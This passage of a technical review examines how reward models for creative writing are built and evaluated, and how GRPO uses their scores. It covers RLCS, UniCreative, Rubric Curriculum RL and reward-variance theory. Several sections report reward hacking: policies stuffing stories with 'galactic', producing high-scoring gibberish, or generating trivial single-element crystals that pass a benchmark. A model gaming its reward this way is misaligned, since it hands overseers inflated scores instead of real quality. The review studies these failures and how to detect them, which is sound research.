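The ceiling formula treats all differences between the designers' judgments as noise, including those that come from consistent personal taste. If one designer always prefers translucent objects and another always prefers woven ones, averaging their judgments hides a real disagreement.

Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) encountered this problem with writing in *SlopBench*. They scored 18 language models on surface signs of formulaic prose, such as repeated openings and stock phrases, and asked visitors to a website which of two texts was sloppier. The models' rankings on these two measures had a Spearman correlation of −0.07. However, the visitors' ratings were very noisy. Simulated votes on 18 equally sloppy models reproduced most of the spread in the ratings by chance alone. Roongta and colleagues also mention, citing a study of individual rankings, that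 an aggregate can hide large differences among voters.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. It ranked the models separately for each of 115 users with at least 25 votes and compared these rankings with the ranking for all users. The average Spearman correlation was 0.043 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.432 with Elo, a rating system from chess.

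Both methods used the same votes, so users' tastes can't explain the gap. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences that Elo smooths towards the aggregate. But a user's Elo ratings start at the same value for every model and depend only on that user's votes. Smoothing therefore pulls the models' ratings towards one another rather than towards the ranking for all users, so it can't by itself create a correlation of 0.43.

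A likelier cause is the small number of votes. The users averaged 59 queries across 20 models, or about six comparisons per model. If a user prefers model A in its only comparison and model B in eight of ten, Elo, which moves ratings in small steps, raises A from 1,000 to 1,016 and B to roughly 1,080. A standard Bradley-Terry fit finds the strengths that make the results most probable. For a model that has never lost, that strength is infinite, so the fit ranks A above B on the basis of one vote.

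Roongta and colleagues estimate that a Bradley-Terry fit with 162 comparisons per model has a standard error of about 27 Elo points. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so with six comparisons per model it would be about 140 points. That is as large as the rating gap between two models when one beats the other 69% of the time.

With many votes, Bradley-Terry is the better method. Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) notes, and with a fixed step size they don't become more precise as votes accumulate. But with only six comparisons per model, Elo's small steps are an advantage. Sparse votes should weaken the Bradley-Terry correlation but not eliminate it, so something else in the fitting may have contributed to the correlation of 0.04.

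The Elo result is better evidence that users share some preferences. The figure of 0.43 probably understates how much they share, because each user's ranking is noisy. In a validation study, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) found that users and experts agreed on 72% to 83% of comparisons, although these comparisons were between a strong model and weaker ones. Users also wrote their own queries, so two people who would agree on every answer may still rank the models differently if one asks mostly about code and the other asks for poems.

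Creative professionals may agree with one another less. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons of marketing ideas from 678 practitioners. They estimated that the highest-rated of 16 models would beat the lowest only 61% of the time. American practitioners tended to favour OpenAI's o3, while British and Australian ones favoured DeepSeek Chat. Each person cast about 16 votes, too few to show whether most people saw little difference between the models or held strong but opposing preferences.

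Having the same people judge the same pairs twice would help separate taste from noise. Han and colleagues' designers could each repeat the texture test a month later. If each designer's two rankings had a correlation of 0.9, then 0.46 of the variance would be shared taste, 0.44 personal taste and 0.10 noise, and a separate reward model for each designer could be worth training. If the correlation were only 0.5, almost all the disagreement between designers would be noise, and their average ranking would represent each designer's taste about as well as any ranking could.

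## Training a storyteller on a learned reward: RLCS

Li and colleagues' method, RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling), uses a generative reward model to train a story-writing policy with 72 billion parameters. They collected human judgments of the stories after training, which no one did for the images that CREward steered. Readers preferred the trained policy's stories to those of its starting model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the published results include no separate ratings of creativity, and the training rewards can't show whether the stories were improving.

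### How the reward model learned to judge

The policy continues a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. The reward model must choose between two continuations and output reasons for its choice. The screenwriters who labelled its first training pairs gave no reasons, so Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write them. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its reasoning only if it chose the screenwriters' favourite both times.

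About 1,400 of the roughly 4,000 pairs (about 35%) passed. On separate test pairs, Gemini agreed with screenwriters 60% of the time. If it was equally accurate here, its verdict must have changed with the order on about half of the pairs, because a pair with one right and one wrong verdict counts as half right (0.35 + 0.50/2 = 0.60).

The reward model first learned to imitate Gemini's reasoning on the 1,400 pairs. GRPO then refined it on the rejected pairs, using the screenwriters' labels, and on the pairs where several commercial models agreed. The model writes eight verdicts per pair, and each earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Li and colleagues multiply these rewards by a weight that depends on the model's uncertainty, which they measure by entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. A verdict counts as uncertain if its entropy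 is above the median for the batch:

| Verdict | Uncertain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The weights are meant to correct confident mistakes and reinforce correct but uncertain verdicts, but they can also make confident, correct reasoning less likely. Suppose all eight verdicts on a pair are right and four of them are confident. Without the weights, the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the pair. With them, the group's mean reward is 1, so the uncertain verdicts get an advantage of +0.5 and the confident ones get −0.5. Li and colleagues report that entropy rose steadily during training and interpret this as continued exploration, but the weights could produce such a rise by themselves.

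A batch can average at most +1, with or without the weights, and only if every verdict is right. The largest reward model averaged about +1 in training but was right on only 68% of the screenwriters' test pairs. It may have memorised some training pairs. Many of the others were probably easy, because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which all the commercial models agreed.

### Agreement with screenwriters

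The test set has 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. The intervals below allow only for chance in which pairs are in the set:

| Scorer | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RLCS reward model (32B) | 68.3% | 64–72% |
| The same model before GRPO | 63.1% | 59–67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 62.0% | 58–66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.0% | 56–64% |
| Bradley-Terry model (32B) | 54.1% | 50–58% |

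The generative reward model's lead over the Bradley-Terry model is far too large to be chance, but its lead over Claude is only just outside the margin of error. Both trained models started from Qwen2.5-32B, so this is a closer comparison of the two kinds of reward model than the one in WritingPreferenceBench. But only the generative model learned from Gemini's reasoning, and the Bradley-Terry model's 54% is very low for a model trained on the task.

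*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse on Chinese creative writing. The reward model that outputs a single number agreed with the labels on 64.7% of pairs, while the generative one, trained on far less data, agreed on 57.5%.

The 68.3% measures agreement with the screenwriters' choices of the better story overall, based on criteria such as coherence, character consistency and dramatic impact, although Li and colleagues describe it as alignment with human judgments of creativity. They also designed the pairs to differ in qualities such as dialogue and pacing, so two ordinary rollouts would probably be harder to tell apart. They don't report how often the screenwriters agreed with one another, so the highest attainable score is unknown.

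The source of the training labels is also unclear. An appendix says that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 annotated the preference data for both kinds of reward model, but the same paragraph and the main text also describe a mixture of human and machine labels. The prompt for the machine labels lists four general criteria, which are faithfulness to the outline, consistent characters, logic, and pacing. Originality is not among them, although the prompt also asks the judge to devise criteria for each task. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to score a competent story that follows its outline above a more inventive one.

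### Turning verdicts into rewards

Li and colleagues use a method from Jia and colleagues to turn the reward model's comparisons into one number per story. For each prompt, they randomly choose one rollout as the reference and give it a reward of 0. Every other rollout gets +1 if the reward model picks it over the reference and −1 if it doesn't.

Take the five stories from the background section, which the reward model there ranked B, C, A, D, E from worst to best. The rewards depend on which story is the reference:

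| Reference | B | C | A | D | E | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| C | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.4 |
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.4 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

Each story is equally likely to be the reference, so the expected group mean is the average of the last column, which is zero. This holds for any group. Let $v(i,p)$ be +1 if the reward model prefers story $i$ to story $p$, and −1 otherwise. If its verdict doesn't depend on the order of presentation, then $v(i,p) = -v(p,i)$, and with $G$ stories the expected mean is

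$$\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{p=1}^{G}\sum_{i\neq p} v(i,p) = 0$$

because every pair appears twice with opposite signs. With this method, then, even the mean reward can't show whether the policy is getting better.

The method also limits the effect of outliers. Story E gets at most +1, whether it is slightly better than the others or the reward model far overrates it. But D and E often get the same reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, restores some of the imbalance. When E is the reference, its reward of 0 becomes an advantage of +2, and the others each get an advantage of −0.5.

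Jia and colleagues discard groups in which nearly all rollouts beat the reference or nearly all lose to it, because an unusually strong or weak reference gives little information about the other rollouts. Li and colleagues don't describe such a filter. Jia and colleagues also state that their rewards have an expected value of zero, but they count a tie as −1, so the true average is slightly lower.

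Li and colleagues nevertheless report that the reward curve rose smoothly throughout RLCS training. They may have plotted a different measure, such as wins against a fixed set of stories. If they plotted these rewards, the rise needs another explanation.

The entropy weights are one possible explanation. Suppose they also apply to stories, and a win over the reference counts as "right". If half the stories win and a share $a$ of the winners are uncertain, the mean is about $-0.25 + 0.25a$. The mean can then rise only from −0.25 to 0, and a rise would mean that more of the winning stories were uncertain, not that the stories were better.

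Position bias is another possibility, because the reference always comes second in the published algorithm. A judge that chooses the first of two equally good stories 60% of the time would give a mean of about +0.2. Jia and colleagues saw a bias of this size in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the policy's stories became more alike during training, more verdicts would depend on position and the mean would rise.

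### What readers preferred

For 300 new prompts, people compared the trained policy's stories with those of three other models:

| Compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard GRPO with the Bradley-Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Even with only one judgment per prompt, all three leads would be well outside the margin of error. This is much better evidence than a model-judged score, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. In the published algorithm, each update combines the reward with further supervised training on excerpts from published novels, so some of the gain over the starting model could come from that extra training.

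The comparison with Gemini has a similar problem, because the starting model might have done well against Gemini even before reinforcement learning. It had already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, and then on about 5,000 examples with the kind of background, outline and character profiles that the task uses. Li and colleagues don't report how the starting model compared with Gemini.

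Two other comparisons test parts of RLCS separately. Changing only the reward model, from Bradley-Terry to generative, gave a win rate of 62.7%. Adding the entropy weights gave 58.9%. The first result shows only that a reward model with 68% agreement trains a better policy than one barely above chance, not that generative rewards are better in general.

Li and colleagues say they also collected ratings of coherence, creativity and engagement on a scale from 1 to 12, but they don't give the results. They don't say how many people took part, whether they were screenwriters, how closely they agreed, or whether they knew which model wrote each story. The policy's stories may be more original, or may only follow the outline more carefully.

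### Why agreement can change during training

Overoptimisation can happen even with a reward model that did well on its test, because training changes the stories it has to judge.

Suppose a reward model picks the better story in 70% of pairs, except that it always prefers a story set in space to one that isn't. Also suppose that the setting has nothing to do with quality, so the reward model is right in only half of these mixed pairs. GRPO will make space stories more common:

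| Share of stories set in space | Mixed pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before training) | 4% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 98% (after training) | 4% | 69% |

Before training, the flaw lowers agreement by less than one percentage point, which a test with 500 pairs could not detect. After training, agreement is back at 69% because nearly all the stories are set in space. A researcher who checked agreement at the start and end would find nothing wrong, even though the policy now writes only one kind of story. Readers would notice the change if they compared early stories with late ones.

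Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied overoptimisation in 2022, using a second reward model in place of human raters. They found that the training reward can keep rising while true quality falls. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, give a formula that helps explain when this happens. Take two rollouts for the same prompt, let $\Delta$ be the difference in their true quality, and let $q$ be the probability that the judge prefers the better one. Choosing the judge's favourite instead of a random rollout raises expected quality by

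$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

If the two stories always differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.04. Motwani and colleagues show that, for an idealised, very small training step, the policy's average quality changes in proportion to this gain.

The gain depends on the current policy's stories, so it can shrink or change sign during training. It falls to zero if the stories all become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the gain is −0.02 and training makes the stories worse. Each pair is also weighted by its difference in quality, so a judge that is right about most pairs could still make the stories worse if it is wrong about the pairs with the largest differences.

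### Rising rewards and falling quality

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy on the scores of LitBench's Bradley-Terry model for 200 steps of 512 rollouts. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on Creative Writing v3, a benchmark graded by a language model, peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end.

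By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the policy's written reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from also rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model scored only the stories.

As a remedy, Baldo and colleagues have another language model read 32 rollouts every five steps and look for habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It writes a penalty for each habit, and a judge then subtracts 0.5 from a story's reward for every penalty that applies. With these penalties, the reward ended lower, at about 10.9 compared with 12.2, but the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

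They also tried to repair a reward model for a policy that acts as a mental health counsellor by adding about 15,000 pairs that showed the bad habits from the first run. The repaired model's accuracy on its test set was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original. The new policy still exploited the repaired model, mostly through different habits. Test accuracy did not reveal either set of flaws.

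The same pattern occurs with images. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the score from a reward model called HPSv2 kept rising after image quality collapsed at around step 160, when the colours became heavily oversaturated.

Jia and colleagues' experiment shows that the more accurate reward model can train the worse policy. They trained the same starting model on each reward. The policy trained on the more accurate, single-number reward produced mostly gibberish early in training. On their own writing test, it scored 2.83, compared with 3.84 for the policy trained on the less accurate generative reward. Its responses averaged 417 units of text explaining how well they met the request, compared with 58 for the other policy. The two runs also converted scores into advantages differently, so the reward model may not be the only cause.

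Another reward model, trained on human preferences for the same set of requests, scored that test. Jia and colleagues collected direct human judgments only for a second pair of policies, which had supervised training first. On 166 requests, people preferred the generative-reward policy 28 times and the other policy 18 times, and rated the rest about equal. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. People clearly preferred the generative-reward policy to its starting model, by 47 to 13.

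These experiments provide good evidence of overoptimisation in creative writing, but most of it does not come from human judgments. Baldo and colleagues used a model-graded benchmark to track quality during training, while Li and colleagues and Jia and colleagues report human comparisons only for finished policies. Human ratings of stories from several points in one training run would show when readers stopped noticing an improvement.

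### UniCreative: a reward made of wins and penalties

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2026) uses a similar reward for both long stories and short texts such as greetings. Its reward model writes criteria for each request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, and then compares two responses. Each rollout is compared with another drawn at random from its group and gets +2 for a win or −2 for a loss. It also loses 5 points for planning a short text or not planning a long one, and up to 5 more if its length is wrong.

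If the reward model ignores order, the wins and losses again average zero, so any lasting rise in the total reward must come from fewer penalties. Such a rise would mean that the policy has learned when to plan and how much to write, but it wouldn't show that its writing had improved.

Wei and colleagues report that their reward model reaches 80.7% agreement on LitBench. This is probably agreement with Reddit votes, although they describe it as agreement with commercial language models. The same table lists those commercial models as competitors, and their scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 are exactly the ones that Fein and colleagues reported for agreement with Reddit votes. If the description is correct, the 80.7% shows only that the reward model's preferences match those of other models.

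That would be slightly better than the 78% that LitBench's own reward model reached. But the UniCreative reward model was also trained on LitBench's pairs, so the test doesn't show how well it judges a policy's new stories. Baldo and colleagues' "galactic" stories came from training against a reward model with nearly the same agreement with human judgment.

The main evidence of improvement on long texts comes from WritingBench, a benchmark graded by a trained language model. UniCreative raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. But in Jia and colleagues' experiments, the policy that had started producing gibberish scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, the highest of any model they tested, so human readers need to confirm any gain on this benchmark.

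### Rubric Curriculum RL: changing the target

Motwani and colleagues try to prevent overoptimisation by changing what the reward measures during training. A frozen copy of the starting model compares each rollout with every other in its group on a single criterion, such as plot. A rollout's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion, which gets half the total weight while the earlier ones share the rest.

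The researchers chose 100 training steps because of what happened when they trained policies on one criterion at a time. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. In another run, they used a fixed checklist with absolute scores as the reward. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against its starting model did not consistently improve.

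In the five-story example, the win shares would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their mean is always one half, so this reward can't show progress either, as Motwani and colleagues point out. They measure progress separately, by having GPT-5.2 compare the policy's stories with those of the starting model. Because the starting model doesn't change, a rising win rate indicates improvement, at least as judged by GPT-5.2. The policy's win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300, while that of the policy trained on the fixed checklist levelled off at 55% to 65%.

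Their human evaluation is more informative than the one for RLCS. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained policy and its 4-billion-parameter starting model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time overall and 66.5% for creativity. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.548 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

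The human judges' overall preference is close to GPT-5.2's 73.9% on one of the benchmarks, which is some reason to trust that judge here. Other model judges gave less favorable results. On Creative Writing v3, the win rate was 69.3% according to GPT-5.2 but 59.2% according to Claude Opus 4.5. When Claude scored the stories separately against a rubric, the trained policy scored slightly lower than its starting model (40.0 versus 40.8).

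The annotators compared only the final policy and the starting model. Their judgments show that training helped, but the claim that changing the criteria prevents a later decline is based on judgments by models. The same annotators could test that claim directly by comparing stories from steps 100, 500 and 1,300 and from the fixed-checklist run.

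## How to tell a general improvement from a few high-scoring outliers

Win-based rewards, such as the one in Motwani et al., have a fixed group average. When a reward model scores each story separately, the average can rise, and researchers usually report the rise as progress. The same rise can come from a small gain in every story, a large gain in a few, or gains on some prompts that outweigh losses on others.

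### Three runs with the same average

Suppose that before training, a policy's stories have a mean reward of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with no differences between prompts. Three invented training runs each raise the mean to 6.3:

- In run A, every story gains 0.3.
- In run B, 90% of stories score as they did before, and the other 10% centre on 9.0.
- In run C, stories for half of the prompts (mysteries, say) centre on 7.2, and stories for the other half (love stories) centre on 5.4.

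Around each centre, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last row of the table gives the chance that a new story outscores an old one for the same prompt:

| | Before | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10th percentile | 5.36 | 5.66 | 5.39 | 4.98 |
| Median | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.07 | 6.3 |
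| 75th percentile | 6.34 | 6.64 | 6.48 | 7.2 |
| 95th percentile | 6.82 | 7.12 | 9.0 | 7.84 |
| New story beats old | 50% | 66% | 55% | 58% |

In run B, the 90% of stories that are ordinary beat an old story half the time, and the 10% that are outliers nearly always do, so a new story beats an old one about 55% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1). Someone who reads one story from this policy will probably notice no change. Run B could still be the more useful policy if only the best of many outputs matters.

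Runs B and C have the same mean and standard deviation, but run C has no outliers. Its extra variance comes from the difference in scores between mysteries and love stories. A higher mean with a higher variance is therefore a reason to look for outliers, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

### Comparing the scores

The first check is to score both checkpoints on the same prompts, with the same sampling temperature, length limit and number of stories per prompt. Suppose a policy always averages 7.2 on mysteries and 5.4 on love stories. If mysteries make up a third of the prompts in the first test and half in the second, the mean rises from 6.0 to 6.3 without any training. The best score also rises with the number of stories. With the scores from before training, the best of 8 stories averages 6.7 and the best of 64 averages 7.2.

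The next step is to plot both histograms and compare matching percentiles. In run A, every percentile rises by 0.3. In run B, the 10th percentile rises by 0.03 and the median by 0.07, and the histogram has a small second hump around 9.0. The comparison needs a fair number of stories, because with 50 independent stories from each checkpoint, the change in the median has a standard error of about 0.13, which makes a rise of 0.3 hard to distinguish from a rise of 0.07. With 500 stories, the standard error is about 0.04.

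The third check splits the variance into three parts:

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{prompt differences} + \text{output spread} + \frac{\text{scoring noise}}{k}$$

Estimating the parts requires generating $n$ stories for each prompt and having the judge score each story $k \geq 2$ times. The variance among a story's repeated scores, averaged over stories, estimates the scoring noise. The variance of the stories' average scores within each prompt, minus the scoring noise divided by $k$, estimates the output spread. The variance between prompt means, minus the within-prompt variance of the story averages divided by $n$, estimates the prompt differences.

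If the scoring noise is 0.05 and each reported score comes from one call, the three runs split as follows:

| Source of variance | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt differences | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Output spread | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| Scoring noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The histogram and the split are both necessary. If training had raised every story for one prompt in ten to around 9.0, the pooled histogram would be identical to run B's, but the extra variance would be between prompts. If the stories for every prompt had instead become more varied around 6.3, the split could match run B's, but the median would be 6.3 rather than 6.07.

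### Margins of error, reward terms and human ratings

Stories for the same prompt tend to have similar scores, so they aren't independent evidence about new prompts. Suppose run C's test has 40 prompts, with 20 stories per prompt from each of the old and new checkpoints. Treating all the stories as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.38 for the rise in the mean. Allowing for differences between prompts widens it to 0.02 to 0.58.

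Resampling by prompt is the usual way to get the wider interval. This means drawing 40 prompts at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeping all the old and new stories for each one drawn, and computing the rise. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from several thousand such draws. The same procedure works for the median and for the chance that a new story beats an old one.

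If the reward is a sum of several terms, recording each term separately shows which ones changed. UniCreative's total reward, for example, could rise solely because the policy incurred fewer penalties for length and planning. Each term's variance within a group of rollouts matters as well as its mean, because GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts in the same group.

These checks describe only the scores, so people still have to judge the stories. For each prompt, readers compare the top-scoring stories from the two checkpoints and, separately, the median-scoring ones, without knowing the scores or which checkpoint wrote which. If they prefer the new story in both comparisons, the improvement is probably general. If they prefer only the new top stories, the gain is limited to a few outputs, as in run B. If they don't prefer the new top stories, even though these score about two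 points higher than the old ones, the reward model probably overrates them. Reliably detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 independent judgments for each comparison.

### What GRPO does with one high score

Suppose that seven of eight rollouts get the same score and the eighth scores higher by $d$. The group mean is then $d/8$ above the tied score, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{7}/8$. The high rollout's advantage is

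$$A = \frac{d - d/8}{d\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The lead cancels out, so the best story gets the same advantage whether it leads by 0.1 or by 3. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. (It also removes a normalisation by response length.) The two methods treat the lead very differently:

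| Lead | Best story, divided | Other seven, divided | Best story, undivided | Other seven, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| 3 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.63 | −0.38 |

Division gives a trivial lead of 0.1 as much influence as a lead of 3. Without it, the larger lead has 30 times as much influence, which is right if the story really is that much better but harmful if the reward model has overrated it. The undivided update follows the gradient of the mean reward, which is the same for runs A and B.

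On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, a correct answer always scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one. When only one of eight answers is correct, removing the division by the standard deviation shrinks that answer's advantage by nearly a factor of three, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). With a learned reward, the gap between the best answer and the rest isn't fixed, so the effect varies from prompt to prompt.

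*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rollout's advantage in a group of $G$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, however extreme its score. For a group of eight, the limit is $\sqrt{7}$. But as an outlier's score becomes more extreme, the differences between the other rollouts' advantages shrink towards zero.

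In a group of eight stories, seven ordinary ones might score 5.3, 5.6, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.7. If the eighth scores 6.0, the best and worst of the seven have advantages of +1.69 and −1.69. If the eighth scores 9.0 instead, those advantages become +0.30 and −1.00. The outlier gets +2.44, so the policy learns much more from it and less from the differences between the ordinary stories. In run B, where one story in ten is an outlier, 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one.

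*MC-GRPO* (2026) tries to make small groups less sensitive to such scores. It samples one extra rollout, subtracts the median from every score, and divides by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. Adding a ninth story at 6.1 to the example gives a median of 6.1 and a median absolute deviation of 0.3. The best and worst ordinary stories now get advantages of +2.0 and −2.7, so they remain clearly separated. But the outlier's advantage grows to 2.9/0.3, or about 9.7, unless something else limits it.

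Li, Tian and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable when all the rollouts share one scale and the method uses their raw distances from the centre. Their method passes each distance through a function that levels off, so that a very large distance counts for little more than a large one. It did better than the method it builds on in mathematics, summarisation and tool use, but they did not test it on creative work.

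The opposite problem arises when nearly equal scores produce large advantages, which *Pref-GRPO* calls "illusory". In one of its experiments, scores from the reward model UnifiedReward kept rising while the images gradually took on an unnaturally dark style. The paper instead rewards each image by its win rate within its group, much as Motwani and colleagues later did for stories.

Win rates limit outliers, as the wins and losses in RLCS do, but near-ties can still produce large advantages. Eight images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33 however similar the images are. The method therefore depends on the reward model being more reliable at comparing similar images than at scoring them separately, which *Pref-GRPO* argues is usually true.

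*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also finds that division can greatly overstate advantages. It suggests dropping prompts whose images get nearly equal scores, using a reward model that better distinguishes between images, or changing the division.

It is less clear how much this choice matters in practice. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics for 80 steps reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO. The difference between the methods was no larger than the variation between runs. Answers were scored only as right or wrong, so the test could not include a case where one response scores 9.0 and the rest of its group score about 6.

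### Why a narrow spread can slow learning

Run A's lower variance can be a disadvantage, because the policy gets little information about what to change if the reward model gives every story almost the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance slows training even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

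Their theorem gives a minimum for the time $t$ that training needs to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount:

$$t \geq C \times \left(\text{average within-prompt reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the size of the increase, the length of the outputs, the policy's architecture and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The variance is measured over the starting policy's outputs. The limit applies to both the reward used in training and true quality.

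Shrinking each of a reward model's scores to a tenth of its original distance from the mean keeps the scores in the same order, so pairwise accuracy doesn't change. But the variance falls by a factor of 100, and the minimum training time rises by a factor of about 4.6. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen if the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good output. Because the variance depends on the policy's outputs, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

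Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on general requests with seven different rewards. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgment. Five of the rewards were new models trained on its preferences, one was ArmoRM itself, and one kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed the scores together. These are three of the seven:

| Reward | Within-prompt variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
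|---|---|---|
| New model, trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The policy improved more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the data, it also improved more slowly with ArmoRM than with one of the new reward models, even though ArmoRM graded the results.

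Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28. With only six rewards, the 95% interval for 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The average of variance and accuracy correlated with improvement at 0.94. The benefit of high variance is limited, because over longer training the less accurate rewards levelled off sooner and could start to make the policy worse.

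Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise their variance but also amplify the noise in the estimated update. It didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments. GRPO similarly rescales the scores when it divides them by each group's standard deviation, and this can also amplify noise.

The theorem concerns training, but a perfectly accurate reward model used only to choose among several finished outputs always picks the best one, however close their scores are.

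### A creativity score that was already at its maximum

*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, October 2026) shows what can happen when one term in a reward has no variance. The researchers used GRPO to train a model that proposes crystal structures. A benchmark measured the share of 2,500 proposals that were unique, new and metastable (about as stable as known competing materials). Before training, the share was 13.4%.

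In one run, they used the reward from an earlier system, Chemeleon2. One of its four terms is creativity, which is high when a structure matches neither a known one nor another one in the batch. The table gives each term's average under the untrained and trained models:

| Reward term | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 1.000 | 0.994 | −0.006 |
| Variety of compositions | 0.473 | 0.648 | +0.175 |
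| Energy | 0.043 | 0.125 | +0.082 |
| Variety of structures | 0.035 | 0.044 | +0.009 |
| Total | 1.551 | 1.811 | +0.260 |

The total reward rose by 17%, and two thirds of the increase came from greater variety in the compositions. The creativity term was at its maximum from the first step. When every rollout in a group gets the same creativity score, subtracting the group mean cancels it out, so the term "steered nothing", as Prakash and colleagues put it. A chart of average scores would have shown a steady, high creativity score, which would have looked like success.

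The novelty term may occasionally have scored two rollouts differently, since the reported initial novelty of 0.984 is what one known structure in a batch of 64 would give. Either way, the benchmark score rose only to 16.0%, in a single run.

A similar creativity term made more difference in the reward that Prakash and colleagues designed. Training raised the benchmark score to 39.3% without the term and to 45.5% with it. Their reward puts more emphasis on stability, which probably explains the larger effect. When they selected the most stable of 47,795 structures from the untrained model, only 11.5% of the valid ones were new. Training for stability may therefore pull the model towards known materials, and a creativity term can counteract this. The benchmark also counts novelty and uniqueness, so part of the gain comes from rewarding what the benchmark measures.

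An earlier version of their reward had the problem that Razin and colleagues describe. It scored how little a structure's atoms moved when a simulation let them settle. Under a strict version of the simulation, the differences in reward within a group shrank to the level of noise and learning stopped.

Another version shows why inspecting the high-scoring outputs is useful. It raised the number of successful structures from 336 to 939, but successful compounds rose only from 329 to 437. More than half of the 939 were single elements, such as magnesium, packed in a different arrangement, which passed the benchmark's tests without being useful new materials. After Prakash and colleagues added a penalty for single elements, the full reward produced 1,134 successful compounds.

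### When extreme errors are common

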